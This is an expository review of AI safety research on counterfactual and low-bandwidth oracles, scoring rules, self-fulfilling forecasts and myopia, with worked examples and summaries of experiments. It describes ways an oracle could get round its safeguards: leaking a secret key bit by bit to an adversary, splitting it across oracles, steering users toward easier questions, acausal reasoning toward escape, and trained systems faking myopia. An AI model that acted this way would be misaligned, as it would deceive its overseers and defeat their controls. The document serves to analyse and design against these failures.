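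Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 article is the only work on scoring rules that Armstrong's paper cites. It was enough for the formula, but the paper does not draw on the work of economists who had studied forecasts that affect decisions. In Armstrong's design, Alice in effect chooses at random between reading an answer and erasing it, and she scores only the erased answers. Chen and colleagues had used a similar device in 2011, when they had a client choose actions partly at random.

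Two later analyses checked the oracle's incentives using causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues proved that a system can have an incentive to control some part of the world only if a chain of arrows leads from that part to its reward. They describe the counterfactual oracle as alternating between a mode in which people read its answers and one in which it earns rewards, so it never has both the ability and the incentive to influence the world at the same time. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design with two copies of the world, one in which somebody reads the answer and one in which nobody does. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the oracle has no incentive to change the first.

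These diagrams support Armstrong's argument when the oracle gives a single answer. Everitt and colleagues' theorems cover only systems that make one decision, so they can't be used to detect an incentive to mislead Alice today in order to get an easier question tomorrow.

### What Alice can ask

Alice has to define $F$ precisely, because after an erasure an automatic system must work out the value of $F$ without her help. Armstrong considered basing part of that value on her judgments, but he thought this would require great discipline, since she would have to enter them dispassionately and without knowing the forecast.

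She can ask for a probability by letting $F$ be 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise. She can also ask several questions at once, and the oracle then gets the sum of its scores if erasure occurs.

One can also ask the oracle which of several outcomes is most likely, and how likely it is. The oracle names an outcome and a probability, and a scoring rule assigns a score based on that probability and whether the outcome occurs. If the named outcome has probability $p$ and the oracle reports it honestly, its expected score is $g(p)$. Armstrong requires $g$ to be increasing, so that naming the most likely outcome gives the highest expected score.

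This requirement excludes the ordinary Brier score. Suppose the outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With $g(o) = o^2$, the oracle's expected reward for naming each one is 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 respectively, so it names the first. With the Brier score, written as a reward, the expected rewards are −0.25, −0.21 and −0.16, so it names the least likely outcome and gives it a probability of 20%. The forecast is honest but doesn't answer Alice's question, because the oracle chose the event that is easiest to predict.

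### Twenty-six companies and a small neural network

The paper tests the counterfactual reward on 26 fictional companies, one for each letter of the alphabet. Their average profits fall in steps of one from 23 for the first company to −2 for the last, and actual profits vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. A neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units forecasts the profit of a company picked at random.

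If erasure occurs, the company earns its baseline profit, which is what it would have earned without any forecast. If people read the forecast, the company earns

$$0.7 \times \text{baseline} + 0.6 \times \text{forecast}.$$

A higher forecast therefore raises the profit, but by less than the forecast rises. The network learns only from the erased episodes. Wei Dai (2019) points out in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that "erasure" here just means choosing the current episode for training.

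As the network trained, its error fell towards zero on erased episodes. On episodes in which people read the forecast, the error fell at first but never went below a certain minimum. This is because a fully trained network forecasts the baseline, but under the formula, publishing that forecast raises the outcome to 1.3 times the baseline, so the forecast is too low by 0.3 times the baseline. The squared error averages about 15 over the 26 companies, which corresponds to a typical miss of nearly 4.

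The network started with a smaller error on the read episodes than on the erased ones, because a forecast becomes partly self-fulfilling when people read it. For example, if an untrained network forecasts zero for every company, its average squared error is about 167 on erased episodes and 82 on read ones. Anyone who compared only the early results might conclude that the forecasts worked better when people read them.

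The experiment confirms that a network trained on unread forecasts learns to predict what happens when nobody reads them. It doesn't test whether the design restrains a manipulative oracle, since the network had no key to pass on and could not plan beyond its current forecast. The published graph also counts only the erased episodes. With one erasure per thousand answers, 500 training episodes would require about half a million questions.

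### A company with a baseline of 6

Suppose a company would earn 6 if nobody read a forecast, so the counterfactual oracle answers 6. When Alice publishes that answer, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

Every company has a fixed point, at 1.75 times its baseline profit, where the oracle's forecast would be correct even after people know it. If the oracle predicted 10.5, the company would earn 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. Armstrong remarks that because 70% and 60% don't add up to 100%, the oracle can never predict the final profit correctly once people know its prediction, unless the profit is zero. This is true if the oracle forecasts the baseline.

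Whether Alice should prefer 6 or 10.5 depends on what she wants to know. If she wants to find the most profitable company, the counterfactual answers work, because publishing them multiplies every profit by 1.3 and leaves the ranking unchanged. But for an investor who needs the actual profit, the counterfactual answer would be 23% too low.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking an oracle to assume that nobody will learn its answer. Someone who asks a question intends to read the answer, so the assumption is false, and if the outcome depends on what she comes to believe, the answer "describes the wrong world". This objection fits the investor's problem. For warnings, though, it is often right to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when people ask an oracle to identify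 future risks, they want predictions that will turn out wrong because somebody acted on them. Townspeople who ask about flooding, for example, want to know what will happen if they do nothing.

The same work proposes a variant in which erasure events happen only inside the model the oracle uses for planning. Alice then sees every answer, but she has no actual erased episodes in which to check whether the oracle is right about what happens when nobody reads its forecast.

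### Two rules that separate once people read the answer

Armstrong gives two example scoring rules for a quantity such as profit: squared error written as a reward, $-(F-o)^2$, and Savage's $2Fo - o^2$. He notes that they differ only by $F^2$, which the oracle cannot influence, so both are proper.

That is correct for an erased answer. The paper doesn't consider what would happen if a designer kept the scoring rule but dropped the erasure, but its own example supplies the numbers. For the company with a baseline of 6, a forecast $o$ that people read leads to a profit of $F = 4.2 + 0.6o$. If we leave out the random variation, the two rewards are

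$$-(F-o)^2 = -(4.2-0.4o)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad 2Fo-o^2 = 8.4o+0.2o^2 .$$

| Forecast | Profit after people read it | Reward under $-(F-o)^2$ | Reward under $2Fo-o^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | −3.24 | 57.6 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 110.25 |
| 20 | 16.2 | −14.44 | 248 |
| 100 | 64.2 | −1,281.64 | 2,840 |

Under squared error, the oracle's best forecast is 10.5, which comes true. Under the other rule, it gains by raising the forecast without limit, even though the company falls further short each time. This happens because the second reward equals the first plus $F^2$, and an oracle that can raise profits can increase that term faster than its forecasting error grows.

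The oracle's exaggeration is unlimited when the forecast's weight in the profit formula is above one half, as 0.6 is. With a smaller weight, the second rule, $2Fo - o^2$, still rewards a dishonest forecast. Suppose the company earns 0.7 times its baseline of 6 plus 0.3 times the forecast. A forecast of 6 would be accurate whether or not anyone read it, and squared error rewards that forecast. But under $2Fo - o^2$ the oracle does best by forecasting 10.5, after which the company earns 7.35.

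Both results assume that the oracle takes its own influence into account. A simple network like the one in the experiment treats each recorded profit as given when it learns, so the two rules would push its forecast in the same direction by the same amount. If it trained on forecasts that people had read, it would drift to 10.5 under either rule. A designer who tested both rules on such a network would see no difference, because the difference would appear only with an oracle capable enough to work out how its answers affect the outcome.

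Alice could also undo the protection by accident if she asked the same question again right after an erasure. She would probably read the second answer, which would affect the profit used to score the first. If the oracle gives the same answer $o$ both times, it can be right only if $o = 4.2 + 0.6o$, which brings back the forecast of 10.5. The second answer might also reveal K while the first episode was still running. Armstrong tells Alice to wait until the first episode has ended before asking again, because what she does after the rare erasures determines the answers she gets the rest of the time.

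A reader of the forum post about the paper suggested having the oracle assume that all its future answers would go unread too, so that Alice could freely ask again. The reply was that this would base every answer on an extremely unlikely situation. With an erasure rate of one in a thousand, two erasures in a row have a one-in-a-million chance, and after several more Alice would be frustrated and might behave strangely. The recommendation in the reply was to make erasures rarer and not let her ask again.

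### An oracle with a short list of answers

The paper's second design lets people read every answer but limits how much information an answer can carry, so that it cannot contain the key. The 2017 version calls this an on-policy oracle, and the later version a low-bandwidth oracle. Alice supplies a list of permitted answers, such as a thousand research projects, and the oracle picks one. She later rewards it according to how well its choice turned out. For instance, she might fund the chosen project and another picked at random, and reward the oracle if its choice does better. Her judgment can be entirely subjective, so this oracle can handle questions that an automatic system could not score.

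The low-bandwidth oracle doesn't meet the independence condition, so Armstrong advises Alice to choose questions for which this does no harm, such as those about past events whose results nobody yet knows. Asking which shares will rise is a bad idea, because the oracle could make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

The short list protects Alice only if the oracle can't spread K over several answers. Suppose K is six bits long, and Alice wants to know which of a hundred doors hides a prize. One answer chosen from a hundred doors could encode the whole key, so she asks one oracle for the first digit of the door number and another for the second. Each oracle has only ten permitted answers, enough to encode three bits. But she can't reward either oracle until she has both digits and opens a door. By then each oracle can have passed on half the key, and Eve can put the halves together.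 Alice can prevent this by splitting the task so that she can check and reward the first answer before she asks for the second.

### The older conditions and the counterfactual oracle

Economists and statisticians had set six conditions for honest reporting. The counterfactual oracle adds a seventh, that its answer must not affect whether erasure occurs.

| Condition | Treatment in the paper |
|---|---|
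| The report does not change the outcome | Met by construction when erasure occurs |
| The forecaster has no outside stake in the outcome | Stipulated, since the oracle wants only its reward for the episode |
| An extra point of reward is always worth the same | Not discussed, though maximizing expected reward implies it |
| The forecaster can't gain on later reports, or ignores such gains | Stipulated as episodic reward |
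| The client records the outcome correctly | Stipulated, with an automatic system and a defined source |
| The forecaster does try to maximize the expected score | Stipulated |
| The report does not affect whether erasure occurs | Not discussed |

The design was built to meet the independence condition, and it does so without assuming that people will ignore the oracle or that its forecasts are harmless. Meeting this condition makes the no-stake condition less important, because an outside stake gives a forecaster with linear utility no reason to lie about an event she can't influence.

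The oracle must also be unable to influence whether erasure occurs. Suppose it expects the company's profit to average 6, with a standard deviation of 1, and it scores zero if erasure does not occur. Under $-(F-o)^2$, its expected score if erasure occurs is −1, so it has an incentive to have its answer read. Under $2Fo - F^2$, its expected score if erasure occurs is 36, so it has an incentive to have its answer erased. If its answer could change the chance of erasure, the two "equivalent" rules would give it opposite incentives.

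A random device that the oracle can't predict or affect would easily prevent this. But in the paper, Alice can also run automated tests on an answer before deciding whether to receive it. A designer might treat an answer that fails the tests as erased, and score it. Under $2Fo - o^2$, the oracle could then gain by writing answers that fail.

The assumption that the oracle maximizes its expected score is harder to guarantee for a trained system, because training on $I_E\,S(F,o)$ may produce a model with a different objective. In September 2019, Wei Dai gave this as one of his reasons for calling the paper's description of its two designs as "both safe and useful" wrong or misleading.

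The episodic assumption matters most. In the earlier rain example, the oracle assigned rain a 70% chance but reported 90% so that its users would ask an easier question the next day. Now suppose each answer has a 1% chance of being erased, and the oracle is scored only on erased answers. Exaggerating today raises its expected penalty by 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004. But there is a 99% chance that people read today's answer and choose the easier question, which lowers tomorrow's penalty by 0.24 if tomorrow's answer is erased. The expected reduction is 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.24, or about 0.0024. An oracle that minimizes its total penalty over both days therefore still does better by misleading its users, even with erasures and a strictly proper rule.

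### How closely the paper examined episodic reward

Armstrong and O'Rorke listed the assumption that tasks are episodic among the conditions of the problem, called it "crucial" for the low-bandwidth oracle, and repeated in their conclusion that the designs work as long as it holds. Their example of the hundred doors shows in detail how two oracles could defeat Alice if their episodes overlapped.

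The 2017 version also has a short section on oracles that are "slightly non-episodic", meaning that they give a very small value to later episodes or to other oracles. If the assumption that oracles are episodic fails entirely, Armstrong writes, "then there is no safety", because the oracles can leak K bit by bit. If it fails only slightly, Alice can deter leaking by making the oracle give up more reward to do it. For the counterfactual oracle, he suggests allowing fewer significant figures in the answer, so that any misreport must be large and will lower the oracle's score substantially.

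This remedy is weaker than it looks because the oracle is scored only when an erasure occurs. Suppose Alice accepts probabilities only in steps of 0.1, and the oracle believes 0.7. Saying 0.8 to pass on part of K adds 0.01 to its expected Brier penalty if an erasure occurs, so with an erasure rate of 1%, the expected increase is only 0.0001. The oracle benefits in the other 99% of cases, when Eve sees the answer. If that benefit is worth 1 in later episodes, the oracle stays honest only if it gives those episodes a weight below about 0.0001. Making erasures rarer, as the forum reply recommended, would lower that limit further.

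Alice could offset this by dividing the score by the probability of erasure, as Chen and colleagues did with the probabilities of their actions. Saying 0.8 would then worsen the expected score by 0.01 again. But neither step helps if the oracle believes 0.75. The answers 0.7 and 0.8 then have the same expected score, so the oracle can send Eve one bit of K by choosing between them.

Armstrong announced the paper on LessWrong in a short post called *Oracle paper*, dated 13 December 2017 (GreaterWrong, 2017). A commenter imagined being the counterfactual oracle and answering every question with K. The commenter reasoned that Alice would eventually read one of the answers, however often erasures occurred, and the oracle would get its maximal reward. The commenter asked whether the paper assumed that the oracle could not plan long-term.

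Armstrong answered that the reward was episodic, so an oracle that maximized it would have "no interest in the long term". He added that when Alice is going to read K, the episode ends before she does. The reader asked why this was a reasonable assumption, and whether it meant assuming that the AI would "play nice". Armstrong replied that the designers give the oracle its goal, so in theory they can make that goal episodic, and that they can also train the oracle episodically if it needs training.

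The first part of this reply works for an AI whose designers can write its goal directly, which Armstrong's 2015 design also required. It doesn't answer the reader's question for a trained system, because training on one question at a time doesn't guarantee a myopic oracle. The paper gives no method for checking what goal a trained oracle has.

Armstrong and O'Rorke examined what would happen if the oracle cared about later episodes, but they said little about how to build one that didn't. They also treated the danger mainly as a leak of K. The forecaster in the rain example would simply like an easier question, and has no secret or plan to escape. Economists had been studying traders with that kind of motive since at least 2008.

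Another commenter on *Oracle paper* doubted that episodic reward would be enough even if designers could guarantee it. In the commenter's scenario, any oracle that gave a certain kind of answer would gain its freedom, seize power and free all the others. An oracle considering such an answer might reason that similar oracles had probably already faced the same choice and decided the same way. Deciding to give the answer would then raise its estimate of the chance that another oracle was already free and would release it in the few moments before its episode ended, even though its own answer wouldn't cause that release.

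An oracle that followed causal decision theory would ignore this evidence, because its answer can't change what other oracles have already done. Fallenstein's proposal had depended on the machine on the Moon reasoning the same way. The commenter thought that a superintelligence might well take the evidence into account, which could give it a motive to give the dangerous answer even if it cared only about the current episode.

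## Myopia is named as the missing premise, 2019 to 2021

In 2019, AI safety researchers began to call an oracle's indifference to later questions "myopia" and to ask whether training would produce it. Economists had used the word for traders for about a decade. Armstrong and O'Rorke had assumed the property under the name "episodic", but researchers now treated it as a fact about the trained system that needed to be established.

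### Self-confirming predictions

That spring, Armstrong was still mainly concerned with forecasts that change their own outcomes. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had asked him whether the counterfactual oracle needed a reward, or whether a plain sequence predictor, which predicts the next observation in a series, would be enough. Armstrong (2019) answered on 3 May, in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, that a sequence predictor would be enough. Each time an erasure occurs, the predictor receives a special symbol, $e$. It always gives the prediction that would be best if $e$ came next.

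Let $h$ be the history so far, $o$ the next observation, and $p$ and $p'$ any two predictions. The design works if

$$P(o \mid h, e, p) = P(o \mid h, e, p').$$

This equation is the independence condition. After an erasure, the probability of the next observation is the same whatever the oracle predicted.

Without the erasure symbol, the only correct predictions are fixed points, which Armstrong called self-confirming. He thought people could easily understand a counterfactual prediction, since it describes what would have happened if nobody had seen it, but would have little idea where a self-confirming prediction might lie. He suggested asking for both and comparing them, because a large difference shows that the self-confirming prediction could be manipulative. For the company with a baseline profit of 6, the counterfactual prediction is 6 and the self-confirming prediction is 10.5.

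Armstrong also described a perverse donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 and could give anything up to £2,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict the gift, then gives one pound less than the prediction. The only correct prediction is zero. If the donor instead gives one pound more, the only correct prediction is £2,000,000. The amount on the original cheque makes no difference in either case.

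A little algebra shows how a pound can matter so much. Suppose that publishing a forecast $x$ leads to an outcome of $a + bx$. The fixed point is then

$$x = \frac{a}{1-b}.$$

For the company, $a$ is 4.2 and $b$ is 0.6, so the fixed point is 10.5. If $b$ were 0.99, each extra pound in $a$ would move the fixed point by £100. The donor has $b = 1$, so the only fixed point is at the end of the range. Grunberg and Modigliani had shown that a correct public forecast usually exists, but it may be far from what would have happened without a forecast.

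Armstrong admitted that few donors behave like this, and that most outcomes depend only weakly on forecasts. He worried more about forecasts that suggest a new course of action. If an oracle predicts that a profitable company will earn nothing next year, the owner may give up and close it, which would make the forecast come true.

Erasure solves this problem and myopia doesn't, but erasure leaves the oracle free to care about the next question.

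### An agent that is myopic by definition

In May 2019, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter described a design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave.

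Each episode has $m$ steps, numbered from 0 to $m-1$. At step $j$ of an episode, BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize

$$E\left[r_j + r_{j+1} + \dots + r_{m-1}\right],$$

where each $r$ is the reward at one step. The sum stops at the end of the episode. BoMAI can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the reward that counts. It therefore has nothing to gain from taking over the world, even if it could see exactly how to do so.

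BoMAI remembers and learns from earlier episodes but doesn't plan for later ones, which is the reverse of the 2012 proposal to reset an oracle after each answer.

Cohen and colleagues proved that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over in some episodes so that BoMAI can learn. The mentor does this less often as BoMAI has less left to learn. But nobody could run BoMAI, because it has to consider a vast collection of possible models of the entire world. The safety argument also has a gap, because BoMAI acts on whichever model it finds most probable, and that model might be wrong about what produces reward. Cohen and colleagues fill the gap by restricting the models and adding an assumption, and conclude that BoMAI will probably become unambitious in the long run.

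The room severely limits BoMAI's use for forecasting. To score a forecast of tomorrow's rain, the operator has to stay inside until tomorrow and somehow learn the result without letting any information out. BoMAI suits questions the operator can judge on the spot, such as whether an argument is good, and its design uses no scoring rule for forecasts.

BoMAI is myopic because its inventors defined it as whatever agent maximizes the objective they wrote down. Developers who train a neural network also write down a loss, a penalty for errors, but they then take whatever network the training produces.

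### The easier second question

By early July 2019 Armstrong had offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, with $350 for the best question for a counterfactual oracle, $350 for the best one for a low-bandwidth oracle and $300 for other interesting ideas. According to his announcement, *Contest* (2019), both designs are episodic, so the oracle is "only motivated to best perform on that one episode".

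Alice can choose when to reward the oracle and when to ask it something else, but not what goals a trained system will have.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, entered the contest with a scheme in which a person answers a question if the oracle's answer is erased. The oracle helps the person by answering smaller questions, and its reward depends on how closely its erased answer matches the person's. Wei Dai asked whether the oracle might shape its answers to the smaller questions to make the person's final answer easier to predict.

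Christiano replied that this wouldn't happen if the oracle optimized only for its score on the current question. If it optimized for its performance more broadly, there would be a problem with or without Hubinger's scheme. He wrote that after question 1, "it will be incentivized to make it get an easier question 2". In his reply, also in *Contest*, Hubinger accepted that this would be a problem for any counterfactual oracle.

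A small change to the rain example shows how much weight the oracle must give to later questions for this to matter. The oracle believes that the probability of rain is 0.7. Its users next ask about an event with a 50% probability if it reports 0.7, or one with a 90% probability if it reports 0.9. It answers the second question honestly in both cases.

| First answer | Expected Brier penalty, first question | Second question | Expected Brier penalty, second question | Total |
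|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | A 50% event | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | A 90% event | 0.09 | 0.34 |

Let $w$ be the weight that the oracle gives to the second penalty compared with the first. Lying pays if

$$0.25 + 0.09w < 0.21 + 0.25w,$$

which means that $w$ is above 0.25. The lie costs 0.04 on the first question and saves 0.16 on the second, so an oracle that cares even a third as much about the next question will tell it.

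The Brier score is strictly proper for each question, but this guarantees only that the lie lowers the expected score on the first question. The size of that loss depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, the same lie loses about 0.15 on the first question and gains about 0.37 on the second, so it raises the overall expected score when $w$ is above roughly 0.42.

To make the oracle indifferent between easy and hard questions, the client would have to subtract $p(1-p)$, the part of the expected penalty that comes from the event's uncertainty, but $p$ is what he is trying to find out. If he uses the oracle's report $r$ instead and subtracts $r(1-r)$, he destroys the incentive for honesty. An oracle that believes the probability is 0.9 would expect a net penalty of zero for reporting 0.9 and −0.08 for reporting 0.7, so it would report less confidence than it has.

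Even a perfectly myopic and honest oracle can pass on something dangerous. One entrant proposed asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the message its users would write to their past selves a week later if they never saw its answer. The entrant then noticed that if a hostile AI arose during that week, it could write the message, and an accurate oracle would deliver it. The danger grows if people chain such predictions, because the message could then come from years ahead. The entrant suggested that each time an answer is erased, people stop using the oracle for a period as long as the one it forecasts.

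### What training rewards and what it produces

The exchange between Christiano and Wei Dai became an argument about method. Christiano thought they should "reason from selection" instead of making speculative claims about incentives. He wanted arguments of the form "there is a model with this property, and training will find it". He distrusted arguments that a model will have a property because it is trying to get a high reward and the property is the best way to get one. His example of a bad argument was that an oracle won't manipulate anyone because manipulation doesn't raise its episodic reward.

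Wei Dai asked whether this was an objection to the whole contest, which seemed to invite people to reason from incentives. Christiano said it was an objection to that kind of reasoning in general, though stronger in some cases than in others.

One objection to applying the theory of proper scoring directly to trained systems is that its theorems assume a forecaster who is trying to get the best expected score. A training process selects a network for the answers it has given, and those answers may be compatible with many different goals.

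Hubinger ran into this when he tried to repair his scheme. He proposed subtracting from the oracle's loss on each question its average loss on the related questions. The losses would then add to zero, so the oracle couldn't gain by making all the questions easier. But the subtracted amount doesn't depend on the answer to the current question, so subtracting it doesn't change the direction in which gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss. Hubinger concluded that the repair would make no difference to training. He wrote that gradient descent doesn't distinguish a model whose objective covers one episode from a model whose objective covers many.

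This was convenient in the older theory because a client could add a term like McCarthy's side bet without affecting the forecaster's honesty. But such a term is useless to a designer who wants to change a network's goals.

Christiano was less worried than the others about where ordinary training would lead. He agreed that a system trained on data its own predictions had influenced would converge to a fixed point, but asked why that was bad. He thought the danger came from powerful optimization working against people, and that a system could settle on a self-fulfilling forecast without optimizing in that way. Armstrong's donor example gives some reason to doubt this, since a forecast can end up far from the original outcome even when the system isn't seeking that result. But the example is extreme, and Christiano's view seems reasonable for forecasts that affect events only a little.

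### Partial agency

By the end of September 2019, Abram Demski had made an argument from selection in *Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019). He credited the term "myopia" to Hubinger and used his own broader term, "partial agency", for any system that pursues a goal through some kinds of influence while ignoring others. A good forecaster, for instance, changes her beliefs to match the world but doesn't try to change the world to match her beliefs.

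Demski asked why ordinary supervised learning, in which a network learns from questions with known answers, should produce this kind of restraint. Suppose the network exaggerates the chance of rain and so gets an easier second question. A report closer to 0.7 would have received a lower Brier penalty on the first question, so training after that question pushes the network back towards honesty. After the second question, training strengthens whatever parts of the network took advantage of the easy question, which needn't be the parts that produced the exaggerated forecast.

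The parts that lied therefore take the loss but share the gain with parts that did nothing to earn it, which Demski compared to parasites. He expected the honest parts to win over time. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, usually credits earlier actions for later rewards, so it can teach a system to accept a loss now for a larger gain later.

In the tennis example, Fallenstein had wanted to build an AI that optimized its prediction's score without taking into account how the prediction would affect the player. Demski suggested that supervised learning does something like this by default.

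He gave an important exception to the argument, which assumes that one part of the network produces the lie and a different part benefits from it. If training produces an "inner optimizer", meaning a part of the network that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, that part may do both. Such a network could also give myopic answers throughout training while having a different goal.

Several readers challenged the argument. Wei Dai wrote that supervised learning might still produce a model that tampers with the current question, for example by taking over the computer to change the stored record of the right answer. Hubinger said he would be very surprised if this happened, because a goal about the contents of a computer's memory is complicated and training tends to find simple goals. Demski agreed with Wei Dai that a system could be myopic and still interfere with the world.

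Hubinger instead doubted that Demski's soft boundaries between episodes would rule out long-term goals, because a system with such goals could strategically behave as if it were myopic. He also suspected that a system with ordinary long-term goals might be simpler than a myopic one, in which case training might favour it.

Another reader of *Partial Agency* suggested that evolutionary algorithms, which keep the best of many candidates, would tend to favour models that sacrifice a little now for more later. Demski was sceptical, and in November the reader withdrew the argument. According to a comment on the forum post *predictors as agents*, an algorithm that tries many random settings and keeps the best performer would favour manipulation, while gradient descent wouldn't necessarily, because it improves each prediction locally. Within a year, an experiment had tested this sort of claim.

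### Predict-O-Matic and the predictor that doesn't know itself

On 15 October 2019 Demski published "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a story about a machine that makes predictions and might learn to make them come true. Two days later, in "The Dualist Predict-O-Matic", John Maxwell argued that such a machine wouldn't learn to do this, and offered a $100 prize for a good explanation of how it could go wrong.

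Maxwell pointed out that a self-fulfilling prediction seems to require a predictor that takes its own prediction into account. The machine's model of the world might include an object called the Predict-O-Matic whose forecasts tend to be accurate. But the model wouldn't identify this object as the machine itself unless somebody wrote special code to give the machine what Maxwell called an "ego". The machine also couldn't base a prediction on that same prediction, because it hadn't made it yet.

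Hubinger thought that training would produce the ego. A network that has to describe its own behaviour would store the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes predictions and once in its picture of the world, unless the two merged. He expected them to merge because training favours simpler networks. Maxwell answered that a network doesn't automatically know its own workings, just as people aren't born knowing how brains work, and neither persuaded the other.

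Lukas Finnveden, another reader, argued that the behavior depends on the training data. If developers train the network on outcomes that its own predictions have influenced, a network that happens to find fixed points will make better predictions, and training will select it. If they train it on data that it can't affect and then freeze it, it probably won't find fixed points. Maxwell replied that even a network trained on past cases of its own influence would have no information about which prediction it was about to make.

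Demski described how a self-fulfilling pattern could form without any self-knowledge. If a man often asks the machine what he will do, and tends to do what it predicts, his behaviour becomes a little more regular. The machine then predicts it better, and he follows the predictions more closely. Eventually he settles into habits that neither he nor the machine had as a goal.

This seems right. The simple network that forecast company profits would also drift to a fixed point if it trained on published forecasts, even though it has no representation of itself. Maxwell partly accepted this view in a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*. A predictor might see itself from the outside as something whose predictions always seem to come true, and that belief alone could lead to self-fulfilling prophecies.

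In his reply to Maxwell, Demski also listed several ways the machine could go wrong. One was that it might become non-myopic and accept a worse score on some questions to improve its total. Another was that it might make self-fulfilling prophecies to improve its score on individual questions, which he noted it could do while remaining myopic. So by the autumn of 2019, at least one researcher had distinguished a failure of myopia from a failure of the independence condition.

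### Experiments on learners with a myopic loss

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners trained on a myopic loss behave myopically. In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and otherwise it is hidden. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. These distinctions let them study Christiano's question experimentally.

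Their first test closely resembles the two-question example. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Its loss is the squared error, so the honest prediction is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step, and therefore perfectly predictable.

Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number, but it reduces the expected squared error one step later by the full variance of the first number. If that variance is above 0.25, a learner that minimizes its total loss over time does better by giving the false answer forever.

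The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting now earns half a point more than cooperating. But an agent that always defects gets −1/2 each time, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The experimenters set the discount factor to zero, so training counted only the immediate reward. A myopic agent should defect, so an agent fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

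Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Krueger and his coauthors then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The loss or reward stayed the same, and the method ranked learners only by their performance at the last step of the interval.

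With this addition, learners often failed. They failed more often in larger populations (the experimenters tried 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and when the intervals between copying were shorter. A larger population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate, and frequent copying spreads that learner's behavior.

Selection over several steps could reward a sacrifice, but Krueger and colleagues found failures even when selection took place after every step. In their example, five agents all cooperate and get 0. If one switches to defecting, it gets 1/2, and the method replaces another agent with a copy of it. At the next step, the original defector gets −1/2 because it is playing against its own earlier defection, while the new copy gets 1/2 and replaces it. If we carry the arithmetic one step further, both defectors get −1/2 and the three cooperators still get 0, so the method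 starts replacing defectors with cooperators.

The selection step uses only current reward, but an agent's current reward depends on what it did last time, and agents tend to act the same way each time. Selecting for high current reward therefore also selects for agents whose past behaviour made that reward easy to get.

To separate this effect from planning over a longer period, the experimenters tried two other methods. The first replaced population-based selection with an outer learning process that maximized total reward over an interval, and agents became non-myopic only if the interval was longer than one step. The second was Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, run with no population and no weight on future rewards. It cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs.

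The rewards in the table show how this can happen. If both previous moves were equally common, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would learn to defect. But an agent that usually cooperates mostly receives the reward for cooperating after cooperation, which is 0, while one that usually defects mostly receives −1/2. The two estimates can therefore end up nearly equal. In the failed runs both stayed near −0.07, and the agents kept cooperating even when the experimenters extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

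To get this result, the experimenters started each agent in the cooperative state and gave it one artificial memory of defecting for a reward of −1/2. Without that start, Q-learning always learned to defect. So the experiment shows that a learner with a discount factor of zero can behave non-myopically, but not how often this would happen in practice.

Krueger and his coauthors also proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that makes the next step easier then does so for another learner. This brought failures in the first two tests down to nearly the level of ordinary training and eliminated them for Q-learning. The remedy worked less well with only 10 learners and selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

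The experimenters then built a simplified news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. A small network predicted which article each user would choose. They ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without it. The population-based training used 20 learners and selected for accuracy every ten steps.

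Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further and changed the mix of users faster. Typically only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. The users would have changed somewhat anyway, because the experimenters built that into the model. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%. Context swapping didn't help here, perhaps because the copies of the news service became too different for a learner suited to one to suit another.

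These are toy systems, and the agent in the prisoner's dilemma has only one adjustable parameter, but they show that choosing a myopic loss does not guarantee a myopic system. A company that gives each of several oracles its own group of users and keeps the one with the best Brier score after a month is running a slow version of population-based training. Even if each score is strictly proper, an oracle that has led its users towards easy questions will have a better record. If the company rotates the oracles among the users, as in context swapping, the other oracles also benefit from those easy questions.

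### Specifying and checking myopia

Hubinger's later work with Mark Xu dealt with the reasoning inside a system. Xu and Hubinger call an agent "time-limited myopic" if it gives no weight to the future, which they describe as a discount rate of zero. In their standard example, such an agent imitates a person, and it will never imitate her badly now to make her easier to imitate later.

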